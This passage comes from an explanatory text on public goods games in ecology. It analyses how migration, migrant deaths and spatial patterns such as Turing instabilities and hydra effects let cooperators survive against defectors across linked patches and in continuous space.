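The metapopulation as a whole gains less than the source does. A source among five patches has about 7,700 cooperators, compared with 2,500 with two patches, but five patches without defectors would have 50,000. As a share of the defector-free total, cooperators rise from 12.5% with two patches to about 19% with three, then fall to 15% with five. Each additional sink adds fewer cooperators to the source than the one before, and it also adds a patch without cooperators. Several sources could share the sinks, but each would then also send defectors to the other sources.

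Adding sinks, which are places where nobody can live without immigrants, can also help competing species survive. Schreiber and Kelton modelled two species that compete for breeding sites. When all the sites are good, one species always drives out the other. They proved that adding sinks can let both persist, or let the weaker species replace the stronger one. In their simplest version, only the weaker species can use the sinks. Both species persist if there are few enough sinks, but the stronger species disappears beyond a critical number.

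There the weaker competitor uses the sinks as a refuge, whereas in the public goods game the stronger competitor moves into them. Namba (2007), in *Dispersal-Mediated Coexistence of Indirect Competitors in Source-Sink Metacommunities*, analysed a case closer to the public goods game. Two prey species share a predator, and without migration the same prey species would die out in both patches. Namba proved that this species can survive if it stays put while its stronger competitor moves fast enough. The stronger species then leaves the patch where it does best, which allows the weaker one to grow.

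Namba's patches differ from the outset because the predator dies faster in one of them. That patch is a poor habitat and remains a sink whatever the starting numbers. In the public goods game, a patch that is a sink only because it lacks cooperators could become a source if enough of them arrived. The patches might then become alike, and the rescue would fail.

### What if cooperators are the ones that move?

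We can test whether any large difference in migration rates could sustain cooperation, whichever type migrates more, by letting cooperators spread evenly over two patches while defectors stay where they are, with $T = 1.5$ and $S$ close to zero.

If one patch has no defectors, there is an equilibrium that at first seems much better than the earlier one. Each patch contains about 6,700 cooperators, and one also contains about 3,300 defectors. Cooperators multiply in the patch without defectors and move to the other, where defectors live off them. Together the patches have about 13,300 cooperators, two thirds of the number in a world without defectors.

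To derive these numbers, note that immobile defectors hold steady when $Tx = \delta N$ in their patch. Each patch has the same number of cooperators, $N_C = xN$, and their total is steady when their growth rates in the two patches add up to zero:

$$(x - \delta N) + (1 - \delta N_C) = 0$$

The solution is $x = 1/T$ and $\delta N = 1$. With $T = 1.5$, two thirds of the individuals in the mixed patch are cooperators.

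The collapse starts when a single defector enters the other patch. It meets only cooperators there, so it earns $T = 1.5$, while crowding kills it at a rate of only 0.67. Its descendants therefore multiply at a rate of about 0.83 and double in less than one unit of time. For any $T$, this rate is $T - 1/T$, which is positive whenever $T$ is greater than 1. Once both patches have defectors, the defectors multiply faster in the patch with fewer of them, so their numbers even out, the patches become alike, and both collapse.

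Even rare migration by defectors is thus enough to destroy this equilibrium, as is a single mutation that turns a cooperator in the clean patch into a defector. The equilibrium with mobile defectors withstands both, because its source already contains defectors and a few extra ones soon leave. A stray cooperator in the sink doesn't threaten this equilibrium either, because the cooperator meets almost only defectors and its descendants die out.

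Amarasekare and Nisbet (2001), in *Spatial Heterogeneity, Source-Sink Dynamics, and the Local Coexistence of Competing Species*, reached a similar conclusion about two species competing in two patches, where every migrant survived. A weaker but more mobile species could persist alongside a stronger one if it had a patch that the stronger species never reached. Migrants from that patch kept replacing those lost to competition in the other. When both species could reach both patches and the same one was stronger in each, greater mobility did not save the weaker species.

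## When does the death of migrants turn complete loss into partial or no loss?

Two identical patches collapse together if every migrant survives, because each gets back as many defectors as it sends out. If some migrants die, each patch loses individuals of both types, and it loses a larger share of the type that migrates more. If defectors migrate more, their extra deaths can offset what they gain by not contributing.

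### What counts as migrant loss

Migrant loss $h$ is the fraction of migrants that die on arrival. Bairagya and Chakraborty call it hostility because they have in mind ants that recognise strangers from other colonies and kill many of them. The equations would be the same if a predator caught the migrants halfway, since all that matters is that they left one patch and never joined another. The model also assumes that residents suffer no harm from killing migrants.

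Moving can also take energy and time, expose an animal to risk and make it miss opportunities, whether it is leaving, travelling or settling (Bonte, Van Dyck and colleagues, 2012, *Costs of dispersal*). The model includes only death, so a migrant that survives has the same payoffs as a resident of its type.

*Animal dispersal costs are not universal* (Martinig, Burk and colleagues, 2026) combined 717 measurements from 210 studies of 150 animal species. It found that individuals that moved survived and reproduced, on average, about as well as those that stayed, although biologists have often assumed that moving is harmful. This fits the assumption that surviving migrants do as well as residents, though only about 2% of the data came from insects. It doesn't show that $h$ is usually near zero, because migrants that die often go unrecorded, and most studies end up comparing the survivors with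 residents. Whether $h$ is above zero has to be measured in each species.

### Adjusted payoffs

Suppose each of two patches has $N_C$ cooperators. In one unit of time, $\mu_C N_C$ of them leave each patch and $(1-h)\mu_C N_C$ arrive alive from the other, for a net loss of $h\mu_C N_C$. The same reasoning for defectors gives a net loss of $h\mu_D N_D$. Each patch therefore follows

$$\dot N_C = N_C\,\big[(f_C - h\mu_C) - \delta N\big], \qquad \dot N_D = N_D\,\big[(f_D - h\mu_D) - \delta N\big]$$

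These are the equations for an isolated patch with lower payoffs. Migration lowers a cooperator's payoff by $h\mu_C$ and a defector's by $h\mu_D$, whoever their partners are. The same result holds for any number of identical patches.

Only the difference between the two deductions affects the competition. It is the excess migration loss,

$$\nu = h(\mu_D - \mu_C)$$

and the fraction of cooperators changes as

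$$\dot x = x(1-x)\big[\nu - (f_D - f_C)\big], \qquad f_D - f_C = (T-1)\,x + |S|\,(1-x)$$

Cooperators increase relative to defectors wherever $\nu$ exceeds the defectors' payoff advantage. That advantage is $T-1$ in a patch full of cooperators, $|S|$ in a patch full of defectors, and between these values in a mixed patch.

If cooperators and defectors migrate at the same rate, $\nu$ is zero however many migrants die. If cooperators migrate more, $\nu$ is negative and the deaths hurt cooperators. These results depend on Bairagya and Chakraborty's use of the same $h$ for both types. If residents killed defectors more readily than cooperators, the excess loss would be $h_D\mu_D - h_C\mu_C$, which can be positive even at equal migration rates.

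### Four possible outcomes

If $\nu$ is smaller than both $|S|$ and $T-1$, defectors still outgrow cooperators in every mixture. Equal patches die out, as they do without migrant loss.

With the ant payoffs, $T = 1.5$ and $S = -0.01$, the two thresholds are 0.01 and 0.5, so there is a wide range between them. Suppose $\nu$ is 0.1. Where cooperators are rare, defectors have hardly anyone to exploit, so their advantage is only slightly above 0.01 and cooperators gain ground. Where cooperators are common, the advantage is close to 0.5 and defectors gain ground. The two types therefore coexist, at the fraction of cooperators where the advantage equals $\nu$:

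$$\hat x = \frac{\nu - |S|}{T-1-|S|}$$

If $T-1$ is the smaller threshold and $\nu$ again lies between the two, the same formula gives a tipping point. Take $T = 1.1$, $S = -0.3$ and $\nu = 0.2$. The defectors' advantage is 0.3 when cooperators are rare and 0.1 when they are common, and it equals 0.2 when they make up half the patch. If cooperators start above one half they take over, and if they start below it the patch dies out. (Bairagya and Chakraborty print the condition for this case as $|S| > T-1 > \nu$, but $\hat x$ would then be greater than 1. The order has to be $|S| > \nu > T-1$.)

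If $\nu$ is larger than both thresholds, the share of cooperators grows in every mixture and the defectors disappear. Each patch then settles at $(1-h\mu_C)/\delta$ cooperators. This is slightly below 10,000 if cooperators migrate, but a population without defectors would lose just as many migrants, so the outcome counts as no loss.

*Game-environment feedback dynamics in growing population* (Das Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues, 2021) classifies two-player games by whether defecting is the better choice against a cooperator and whether it is the better choice against a defector. With the adjusted payoffs, defecting earns $T-1-\nu$ more than cooperating against a cooperator and $|S|-\nu$ more against a defector. As $\nu$ rises, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the first of these advantages becomes negative, and the other becomes negative later.

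| Excess migration loss | Adjusted game | Outcome in equal patches |
|---|---|---|
| $\nu$ below $\lvert S\rvert$ and $T-1$ | Prisoner's dilemma | Complete loss |
| $\lvert S\rvert < \nu < T-1$ | Anti-coordination game | Coexistence at $\hat x$, if the population survives |
| $T-1 < \nu < \lvert S\rvert$ | Coordination game | No loss or complete loss, depending on the starting mix |
| $\nu$ above $\lvert S\rvert$ and $T-1$ | Harmony game | No loss |

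A penalty for defecting can change the game in the same way. *Social penalty promotes cooperation in a cooperative society* adds a penalty for confessing, which is how a prisoner defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Depending on the size of the penalty, everybody confesses, nobody does, a stable mixture forms, or the only mixture is unstable. In the public goods game, the penalty is the death of defectors on the way to other patches.

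### A stable mixture can still die out

Coexistence at $\hat x$ means that the ratio of cooperators to defectors holds steady, but the population can shrink to nothing at that ratio. Bairagya and Chakraborty mention that extinction may remain stable in this range for some combinations of parameters, and leave out the condition as too cumbersome. For equal patches there is a short version. At $\hat x$ both types have the same payoff after the deduction for migration, so we can calculate the size of the patch from the defectors alone:

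$$\delta \hat N = T\hat x - h\mu_D$$

The population survives only if $T\hat x$ is greater than $h\mu_D$, so that what defectors get from cooperators exceeds what they lose by migrating. If cooperators never move, $h\mu_D$ is the same as $\nu$, and the condition becomes

$$\nu > \frac{T\,|S|}{1+|S|}$$

With the ant payoffs, the threshold for $\nu$ is about 0.0149 instead of 0.01. At $\nu = 0.012$, for example, the fraction of cooperators approaches 0.4%, where defectors have a payoff of 0.006 and lose 0.012 to migration, so the population shrinks by about 0.6% per unit of time until it goes extinct. The threshold is slightly higher if cooperators migrate too.

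The following table shows the outcomes above the threshold. Here, cooperators never migrate and every migrant dies, so $\nu$ is the migration rate of defectors.

| $\nu$ | Share of cooperators | Individuals per patch | Cooperators per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.4%, in a dying population | none | none |
| 0.02 | 2% | 110 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 720 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1,800 | 320 |
| 0.25 | 49% | 4,800 | 2,400 |
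| 0.4 | 80% | 7,900 | 6,300 |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In a real patch, the last two cooperators would soon disappear by chance, so the practical threshold for survival is well above 0.0149, perhaps several times as high.

Further up, the share of cooperators and the size of the population both grow roughly in proportion to $\nu$, so doubling $\nu$ more than quadruples the number of cooperators. Most of the improvement from complete loss to no loss happens in the upper half of the range.

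No migrant reaches another patch in this example, so each patch differs from an isolated one only in that defectors keep leaving and dying. When patches are equal, avoiding complete loss requires departing defectors to die, but it never requires migrants to arrive from another patch.

### How more deaths can produce a larger population

Bairagya and Chakraborty plot the size of the metapopulation against $h$ for $\mu_C = 0.015$ and $\mu_D = 0.5$, and it grows as migrants become more likely to die. The formulas above show why. If half of all migrants die,

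$$\nu = 0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.015) = 0.2425, \qquad \hat x = \frac{0.2425-0.01}{0.49} \approx 0.474$$

$$\delta\hat N = 1.5 \times 0.474 - 0.25 \approx 0.462$$

Each patch has about 4,620 individuals, of which 2,190 are cooperators. Without defectors it would have 9,925 cooperators, so the loss is 78%.

If all migrants die, $\nu$ doubles to 0.485 and cooperators make up 97% of the patch, or about 9,250 of 9,540 individuals. Without defectors, the patch would have 9,850 cooperators, so the loss has fallen to 6%.

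Fewer individuals die while migrating at $h = 1$ than at $h = 0.5$, even though every migrant dies at $h = 1$. At $h = 0.5$, each patch loses about 620 migrants per unit of time, nearly all of them defectors. At $h = 1$, it loses about 285, because only about 290 defectors remain. The cooperators that replaced the other defectors mostly stay at home and produce more of the shared good.

At these migration rates, every additional ten percentage points of migrant loss adds nearly 1,000 individuals to a patch. With the ant payoffs, greater migrant loss increases the population as long as cooperators and defectors coexist and defectors migrate at least about one and a half times as often. Once the defectors are gone, further migrant deaths reduce the population. If defectors migrate at a rate of 1 instead of 0.5, they disappear when $h$ reaches about 0.51, leaving 9,924 cooperators in each patch.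 Raising $h$ to 1 reduces that number to 9,850.

Ecologists call it a hydra effect when a species becomes more numerous because more of its members die. Defectors show this effect when cooperators do not migrate and every migrant dies. Doubling the defectors' extra death rate $\nu$ from 0.1 to 0.2 then raises their number from about 1,430 to about 2,340 per patch, because cooperators benefit when defectors die and can then support more defectors. The number of defectors peaks at about 2,480 per patch when $\nu$ is close to 0.26, and falls at higher $\nu$.

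Cortez and Abrams (2016), in *Hydra effects in stable communities and their implications for system dynamics*, showed that a species in a stable community can have a hydra effect only if holding its numbers fixed would destabilise the community. This condition fits exactly if we treat cooperators and defectors as two species. Below $\nu \approx 0.26$, cooperators would move away from their equilibrium if the number of defectors were held constant, because a few extra cooperators would produce more of the good and multiply, with no increase in defectors to stop them. Above 0.26, crowding would stop this growth even with the number of defectors held constant.

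There is little experimental evidence that deaths can increase the total population. *When less is more* (Schröder, van Leeuwen and Cameron, 2014) reviewed models and experiments in which mortality increases abundance. The experiments mostly found increases in one life stage, such as juveniles or adults, after deaths relieved competition in another. The models relied on life stages, population cycles or the timing of deaths. In the public goods game, deaths instead change which type dominates the patch, and this mechanism would need its own test.

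### When equal patches become unequal

So far both patches have had the same numbers of each type, but small differences between them may grow. Suppose we move a few cooperators from patch 2 to patch 1, so that patch 1 produces more of the shared good. If patch 1 were isolated, defectors would exploit the extra cooperators and multiply until the patch returned to its old mixture. But if defectors migrate often and many survive, the surplus defectors spread to patch 2 and reduce its cooperators further, making patch 1 a source and patch 2 a sink.

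Fast migration keeps the numbers of defectors in the two patches nearly equal, which nearly fixes the number in each. If cooperators don't migrate, equal patches can therefore become unstable only in the range where the defectors show a hydra effect. Roy and colleagues study this kind of instability, called a Turing instability, but here cooperators and defectors coexist only because migrants die.

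Migrant loss also counteracts the instability, because defectors that die while migrating do not reach the other patch. If half of all migrants die and cooperators never move, equal patches are stable only when defectors migrate at a rate above about 0.37. If all migrants die, the patches do not affect each other, and equal patches are stable wherever the population survives.

Unequal states exist even when every migrant survives, if defectors move fast enough. Here is how migrant loss changes the total number of cooperators in the two patches when defectors migrate at a rate of 0.5 and cooperators do not migrate. Without defectors, there would be 20,000 cooperators.

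| Migrant loss $h$ | Equal patches | Unequal patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 210 |
| 0.01 | none | 350 |
| 0.1 | 120 (unstable) | 1,400 |
| 0.3 | 1,600 (unstable) | 3,600 |
| 0.5 | 4,700 | 6,000 |
| 0.8 | 12,600 | 9,200 |

At a migration rate of 0.5, the number of cooperators in the unequal state rises by about two thirds if one migrant in a hundred dies. The effect is so large because this rate is close to the minimum of about 0.38 that the unequal state needs when no migrants die, and small changes have large effects near that minimum.

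When migrant loss is low, unequal patches have more cooperators than equal ones because one patch acts as a sink, taking in defectors that would otherwise stay and exploit cooperators in both patches. When migrant loss is high, most departing defectors die anyway, so a sink helps little and the second patch is more useful for supporting cooperators.

In the last two rows, both kinds of state are stable, because stationary cooperators cannot recolonise a patch that has lost them. This changes when cooperators migrate at a rate of 0.015. At $h = 0.5$, the source would send about 45 living cooperators to the sink per unit of time. That is enough for cooperators to start multiplying there, so the second patch stops being a sink. In the equal state, the two patches together have about 4,400 cooperators.

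### Reading the stability diagrams

Bairagya and Chakraborty map these outcomes in diagrams, one for each value of $h$, with the migration rate of cooperators on the horizontal axis and that of defectors on the vertical axis. In red areas everything dies out. In yellow areas the outcome is either extinction or an unequal state, depending on the starting numbers. In green areas only unequal states survive, and in blue areas equal patches survive.

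Without migrant loss, the diagram for the ant payoffs has only red and yellow areas. With $h = 0.5$, green and blue areas appear above them.

The line

$$\mu_D = \mu_C + \frac{|S|}{h}$$

marks where $\nu$ equals $|S|$. Below it, a few cooperators in a dying patch of defectors become an even smaller share of it, and extinction is stable. The line drops as more migrants die. If cooperators never move, it lies at 0.1 when $h$ is 0.1, at 0.02 when $h$ is 0.5, and at 0.01 when $h$ is 1.

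Solving the equations for $h = 0.5$ and stationary cooperators gives the order of the areas along the left edge of the diagram. If defectors migrate at a rate below about 0.02, nothing survives. Just above that rate, any survivors number fewer than 200. Between about 0.03 and 0.37, only unequal patches survive. Above 0.37, equal patches are stable, and they become free of defectors when the defectors' migration rate reaches 1.

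Bairagya and Chakraborty checked their analysis for one of the diagrams by solving the full equations numerically at a grid of 64 points, using ten random starting states at each. Every run ended in the state shown by the colour at that point.

In the yellow areas, extinction can be stable alongside a surviving state because the two involve different mixtures of cooperators and defectors. With $h = 0.01$ and $\mu_D = 0.5$, as in the table above, $\nu$ is only 0.005. In a patch of almost all defectors, a cooperator's payoff is 0.01 lower than a defector's, and the defectors' migration losses offset only half of that difference, so cooperators stay rare and the population dies out. However, a source with about 19% cooperators can persist because it steadily loses defectors to the sink. The boundary between the two outcomes depends on the numbers in both patches, and the corresponding unstable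 equilibrium has about 2% cooperators in the source.

Extinction is no longer stable once $\nu$ is high enough for both cooperators and the total population to increase from very low numbers. With the ant payoffs and stationary cooperators, $\nu \approx 0.0149$ is enough. A nearly extinct metapopulation with a small mixture of both types then recovers, unless it dies out by chance. Bairagya and Chakraborty consider equal patches the more robust form of survival because they never found them stable alongside extinction. That pattern holds for the ant payoffs, where $|S|$ is the smaller threshold. If $T-1$ is smaller, equal patches full of cooperators and extinction can both be stable.

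### No middle ground in the linear public goods game

In the linear public goods game there is no range between the thresholds. Both $|S|$ and $T-1$ equal the defectors' fixed advantage of $c(1-\alpha/G)$, about 0.042 for the standard numbers, and the competition in equal patches reduces to

$$\dot x = x(1-x)\left[\nu - c\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{G}\right)\right]$$

Equal patches always settle at either complete loss or no loss, never at partial loss. The loss is complete if $\nu$ is below 0.042, because cooperators then lose ground in every mixture, and there is no loss if $\nu$ is above 0.042, because they then gain ground in every mixture.

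If $\nu$ exceeds the threshold by 0.001, the ratio of cooperators to defectors takes about 700 units of time to double. A field biologist who visited such a patch would see a mixture that hardly changes, and could easily mistake it for stable coexistence.

Above the threshold, cooperators do far better in the group game than with the ant payoffs. At $h = 0.5$, $\mu_C = 0.015$ and $\mu_D = 0.5$, the group game gives 9,925 cooperators per patch and no defectors, while the ant payoffs gave 2,190 cooperators per patch. The next table compares the migration rates that defectors must exceed when patches are equal and cooperators never move.

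| Migrant loss $h$ | Ant payoffs, population survives | Ant payoffs, no loss | Group game, no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.5 | 0.042 |

With the ant payoffs, lower rates are enough for cooperators to survive, because defectors have almost no advantage once cooperators are rare. Cooperators can win outright at lower rates in the group game, because defectors have only a small advantage when cooperators are common.

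Whether the death of migrants leads to partial loss or no loss in equal patches therefore depends on how the defectors' advantage changes with the number of cooperators. If the advantage grows as cooperators become more common, as it does when additional contributions bring diminishing returns, the types coexist over a range of $\nu$. If it shrinks, there is a tipping point. The linear game is the boundary between these cases, and a small departure from linear returns produces a narrow range of $\nu$ with either coexistence or a tipping point.

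In the linear game, the loss can still be partial when the patches are unequal. If half of all migrants die, defectors migrate at a rate of 0.05, and cooperators stay put, then $\nu$ is 0.025, which is too low to save cooperation in equal patches. But these values also allow a stable state in which one patch has about 8,400 cooperators and 750 defectors, while the other has 250 defectors and no cooperators. A world without defectors would have 20,000 cooperators, so the loss is 58%.

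Bairagya and Chakraborty found that such states always share their area of the diagram with extinction. The diagrams for the group game have yellow areas but no green ones. A green area requires both extinction and equal patches to be unstable. In the linear game, extinction becomes unstable at the same value of $\nu$ at which equal patches full of cooperators become stable. Below that value, two populations with the same migration rates and migrant loss can have opposite fates if one starts with unequal patches and the other with equal ones.

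## What happens across many patches or continuous space?

In the models so far, group size was fixed regardless of how many individuals a patch contained. Most models of many patches or continuous space instead let groups shrink when the population is sparse. Cooperators and defectors can then coexist in an isolated patch, so migration may act on a stable mixture rather than a collapsing one. Every migrant survives in the models below, so defectors dying in transit cannot explain the results.

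### Smaller groups in sparse populations

The ecological public goods game (Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli, *Ecological public goods games*, 2008) treats a habitat as a large number of places. Cooperators and defectors have densities $u$ and $v$, the fractions of places they occupy, and the remaining $w = 1-u-v$ are empty. An individual forms a group by drawing $G-1$ places at random. Empty places add nobody, so groups have $G$ members in a full habitat but fewer in a sparse one. An individual that finds no partners gets a payoff of zero.

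Let each contribution cost 1. In a group of $S$ individuals, a cooperator gets $\alpha/S$ back from its own contribution. With $\alpha = 2.5$, that is 1.25 in a pair, 0.83 in a group of three and 0.31 in a group of eight, so contributing pays for itself in a pair but not in a larger group. Averaged over all groups, the defectors' payoff advantage is

$$f_D - f_C = \sum_{S=2}^{G} P(S)\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{S}\right)$$

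where $P(S)$ is the probability of being in a group of $S$. The table gives this advantage for $G = 8$ and $\alpha = 2.5$.

| Share of places occupied | Average group size, leaving out lone individuals | Defectors' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 | −0.06 |
| 10% | 2.3 | −0.06 |
| 19% | 2.7 | 0 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 0.39 |
| 100% | 8 | 0.69 |

Cooperators earn more than defectors when fewer than about 19% of places are occupied. This can't happen if $\alpha$ is below 2, because contributing then lowers a player's own payoff even in a pair.

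The payoff of a defector is

$$f_D = \alpha\,\frac{u}{u+v}\left(1-\frac{1-w^G}{G(u+v)}\right)$$

The fraction $u/(u+v)$ is the share of cooperators among potential partners, and the bracket is the average share of a group that consists of partners. The densities then change as

$$\dot u = u\,\big[w(f_C+b)-d\big], \qquad \dot v = v\,\big[w(f_D+b)-d\big]$$

Here $b$ is the birth rate without any shared good, and $d$ is the death rate. Births are multiplied by $w$ because offspring need an empty place.

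### Partial loss without migration

Cooperators and defectors can coexist because density and payoffs regulate each other. When the population is dense, groups are large and the proportion of defectors rises. The shared good then shrinks, births fall, and the population declines. As groups become smaller, the proportion of cooperators rises and the population recovers.

The swings in this cycle may shrink or grow, depending on the multiplier $\alpha$. Hauert and colleagues worked out the thresholds for $G = 8$, $b = 1$ and $d = 1.2$, where defectors can't survive alone because deaths exceed baseline births. If $\alpha$ is between 2.08 and 2.37, a mixed equilibrium exists but is unstable, and the population dies out. For most of this range, it dies out after swings of increasing size. Between 2.37 and 6.53, the mixture is stable. Above 6.53, cooperators displace defectors, even when $\alpha$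 is below the maximum group size of 8.

At $\alpha = 2.5$, cooperators occupy 7.8% of places and defectors 11%. Without defectors, cooperators would occupy about 52%, so an isolated population suffers a loss of 85%, compared with a complete loss in the linear game with fixed groups.

Extinction remains stable in all these cases. Even without defectors, cooperators at $\alpha = 2.5$ die out if they occupy less than about 2.3% of places, because they find partners too rarely for births to keep up with deaths. A handful of cooperators could refill an empty patch in the earlier models, but here they need to arrive in sufficient numbers.

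If baseline births exceed deaths, the population never dies out, but the shared good can still disappear. With $d = 0.8$, defectors can occupy 20% of places on their own, and they eliminate cooperators if $\alpha$ is below about 2.55.

### How fast defectors break up a uniform mixture

Suppose a large habitat contains the same mixture everywhere, and that this mixture is stable without movement. Movement has no effect while every location is alike, but it can make small differences between locations grow, which is called a Turing instability.

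The effect of a small excess of either type on the mixture at $\alpha = 2.5$ shows how this happens. The figures come from the growth equations and are given per extra individual per unit of time.

| | Change in cooperators | Change in defectors |
|---|---|---|
| One extra cooperator | +0.15 | +0.31 |
| One extra defector | −0.23 | −0.24 |

If a few extra cooperators gather in one spot by chance, both types multiply there, though defectors multiply faster. As with two equal patches, fast-moving defectors leave before they can push the cooperators back to their old density, so the cluster keeps growing. The departing defectors exploit cooperators in the surrounding area, where the shared good shrinks and both types become rarer. This area then has few defectors to send out, so cooperators farther away can multiply and start another cluster. The process repeats until clusters and gaps fill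 the habitat.

Crowding limits the clusters' growth. As a cluster fills, its groups get larger, cooperators lose more by contributing, and offspring have fewer empty places to occupy. The pattern settles when these effects and the slow departure of cooperators balance the cluster's growth. Defectors are still present throughout, but they are spread more evenly than the cooperators they exploit.

### The required ratio of movement rates

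In continuous space, a diffusion coefficient measures how fast a type spreads by random movement. Let $\kappa$ be the defectors' coefficient divided by the cooperators'. We can write the entries of the table as $a_{CC} = 0.15$ and $a_{DC} = 0.31$ for the effects of an extra cooperator on cooperators and defectors, and $a_{CD} = -0.23$ and $a_{DD} = -0.24$ for those of an extra defector. A stable mixture breaks up if

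$$\kappa\,a_{CC} + a_{DD} > 2\sqrt{\kappa\,(a_{CC}a_{DD} - a_{CD}a_{DC})}$$

The left side compares how strongly cooperators reinforce their own growth with how strongly defectors limit theirs. Raising $\kappa$ gives more weight to the cooperators. The right side represents the pull back towards the mixture, which grows only as the square root of $\kappa$.

With the unrounded values for $\alpha = 2.5$, defectors must move about 9.2 times as fast as cooperators. The ratio must always be greater than 1, because a mixture is stable without movement only if defectors limit their own growth more strongly than cooperators boost theirs. If $a_{CC}$ is negative, no ratio is high enough, because extra cooperators then reduce their own growth through crowding.

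In a large continuous habitat, only the ratio of the two coefficients matters. Doubling both makes the clusters and the gaps between them about 1.4 times as wide but doesn't change the densities within them. In a network of patches, the distances are fixed, so the actual migration rates matter too, as they did with two patches.

### Preventing extinction and reducing a partial loss

In *Spatial dynamics of ecological public goods*, Wakano, Nowak and Hauert (2009) solved these equations numerically on a two-dimensional square, with $G = 8$, $b = 1$ and $d = 1.2$ as above. Depending on the multiplier, patterns either prevented a complete loss or only reduced a partial one.

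When the multiplier $\alpha$ is below about 2.37, a well-mixed population always dies out. But at $\alpha = 2.24$, the population survived in a fixed pattern of clusters when defectors moved ten times as fast as cooperators. Wakano and colleagues call this diffusion-induced coexistence. At still lower values of $\alpha$, the population went extinct despite the movement.

When the multiplier $\alpha$ is above 2.37, the mixture can survive without patterns. At $\alpha = 2.4$ and the same ratio of 10, patterns still formed, but they only reduced a partial loss that the mixture could already survive. The ratio needed for patterns to form rises with the multiplier until about $\alpha = 3.3$. Above that, $a_{CC}$ is negative and the mixture stays uniform at any ratio.

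Patterns also made survival less dependent on the starting densities. Just below the threshold of 2.37, where every well-mixed population dies out, populations in continuous space survived with a broad range of initial mixtures.

The rescued populations were still much smaller than they would have been without defectors. With a ratio of 10, cooperators and defectors together occupied less than a quarter of the places on average, whereas cooperators alone would have occupied about half. Cooperators did outnumber defectors where the patterns kept changing.

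Changes in population density are essential for cooperators to survive. When Wakano and colleagues held density constant, cooperators died out both in a well-mixed population and in continuous space. Their model has no built-in tendency for cooperators to cluster, unlike models that give each individual its own site and let it interact only with neighbours. Random movement tends to smooth out clusters, so something has to keep rebuilding them.

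Patterns don't depend on this particular way of linking density to payoffs. *Pattern Formation in a Spatial Public Goods Dilemma due to Diffusive or Directed Motion* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the shared good explicitly as a resource that spreads through space. In that model, faster-moving defectors also produced patterns, usually with more cooperation.

### Survival at equal movement rates

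Near the threshold, populations could survive even when cooperators and defectors moved equally fast. The proof that equal migration rates cannot save cooperation doesn't apply here, because it assumes that defectors earn more in every patch by some minimum margin, and here cooperators earn more wherever the population is sparse enough.

In a well-mixed population just below the threshold, density rises and falls in ever larger swings until it drops too low to recover. If different parts of a habitat go through these swings at different times, migrants from a recovering area can repopulate one that has collapsed.

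Wakano and Hauert studied how this works at $\alpha = 2.34$ in *Pattern formation and chaos in spatial ecological public goods games* (2011). A few migrants entering an almost empty area die out because they rarely find partners. If enough cooperators arrive, they multiply rapidly, but defectors follow and the local population eventually collapses again. The whole population can survive if each area, before collapsing, sends enough migrants to restart a neighbouring one.

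Waite's simulated microbes survived by a similar sequence of collapse and recolonisation, but they depended on chance to leave a few cooperators free of defectors. The equations here contain no chance events, and defectors never disappear completely from any area. Recovery starts because low density itself gives cooperators an advantage.

The resulting patterns never settle. At the threshold multiplier, a Turing instability requires defectors to move about 4.7 times as fast as cooperators. Near this ratio, Wakano and Hauert saw clusters form and hold still for a while, then change rapidly or vanish. At first the population rose and fell in unison across the whole habitat, and only small patches survived the lows. New clusters grew from these patches, and the swings in different regions gradually became less synchronized.

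At a ratio of 2, well below what the Turing condition requires, the population still survived in irregular, constantly moving patterns. An analysis of small disturbances around the uniform mixture would have predicted extinction, because it captures the growing swings but not the recolonisation that follows.

This behaviour appears to be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. At ratios of 2 and 4, the difference between two nearly identical populations grew about 2.7-fold every four to seven units of time. At a ratio of 100, where the pattern was fixed, such differences shrank. In one simulation that started from a perfectly symmetrical disc of individuals, rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic grew until the pattern visibly lost its symmetry.

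Wakano and Hauert found that the irregular patterns of the chaotic populations lasted for at least a very long time, but they could not rule out eventual extinction. Survival at equal rates is therefore less secure than survival in a fixed pattern, and it occurs only near the threshold.

Making cooperators the faster type doesn't help. In a review of the earlier results, Funk and Hauert (2019), in *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games*, conclude that cooperators cannot save themselves by outrunning defectors. When defectors move more slowly, the population generally behaves as if it were well mixed: it dies out below the threshold and settles into a uniform mixture above it. (The 2009 simulations did show a small chaotic region near the threshold even then.)

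### A thousand linked patches

Roy and colleagues put the same game on a network of 1,000 patches with an average of ten links each, though most patches had only a few links and a small number of hubs had many. Groups had up to 30 members, the multiplier was 4, and the death rate was 1.3. Under these conditions, the mixture in an isolated patch is stable, so cooperators would have survived without migration.

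Defectors moved 100 times as fast as cooperators. The network started with small random differences between patches and settled into a fixed pattern in which cooperators outnumbered defectors in about 35% of patches. Without migration, cooperators did not outnumber defectors in any patch.

| | Without migration | With migration |
|---|---|---|
| Average density of cooperators | 0.020 | 0.102 |
| Average density of defectors | 0.102 | 0.167 |
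| Cooperators' share of the population | 16% | 38% |

Cooperators became five times as common, but defectors increased too, by nearly two thirds, and were still the majority. Without defectors, the density of cooperators would be 0.675. Relative to that density, migration reduced the loss of cooperators from 97% to about 85%.

The migration rates in this example are extreme. In a patch with ten links, defectors leave at a rate of 10 per unit of time and die at a rate of 1.3. At that pace, a defector would move nearly eight times in its life, while only about 7% of cooperators would ever move.

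Patterns can persist at a smaller difference in speed than they need to form. The Turing condition gives a minimum ratio of about 17.5 for these payoffs, and patterns appeared close to that value when Roy and colleagues slowly increased the ratio. When they lowered it again, patterns persisted at ratios of 11 and even 8.6. Two networks with identical movement rates can therefore end up in different states, one uniform and the other full of cooperative clusters, depending on their history.

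A more productive public good doesn't necessarily help cooperators once patterns have formed. At a ratio of 35, cooperators were less common with a multiplier of 8 than with one of 6. Roy and colleagues say this happens because defectors also benefit when each contribution produces more.

### Why well-connected patches have more cooperators

Cooperators were more than twice as likely to be in the majority in the best-connected fifth of patches as in the least-connected fifth. The model sets a migration rate for each link, so individuals leave a patch with 20 links twice as fast as one with 10. Surplus defectors therefore leave a cluster of cooperators more quickly when it is in a well-connected patch. Cooperators also leave these patches faster, but their migration rate is so low that most stay.

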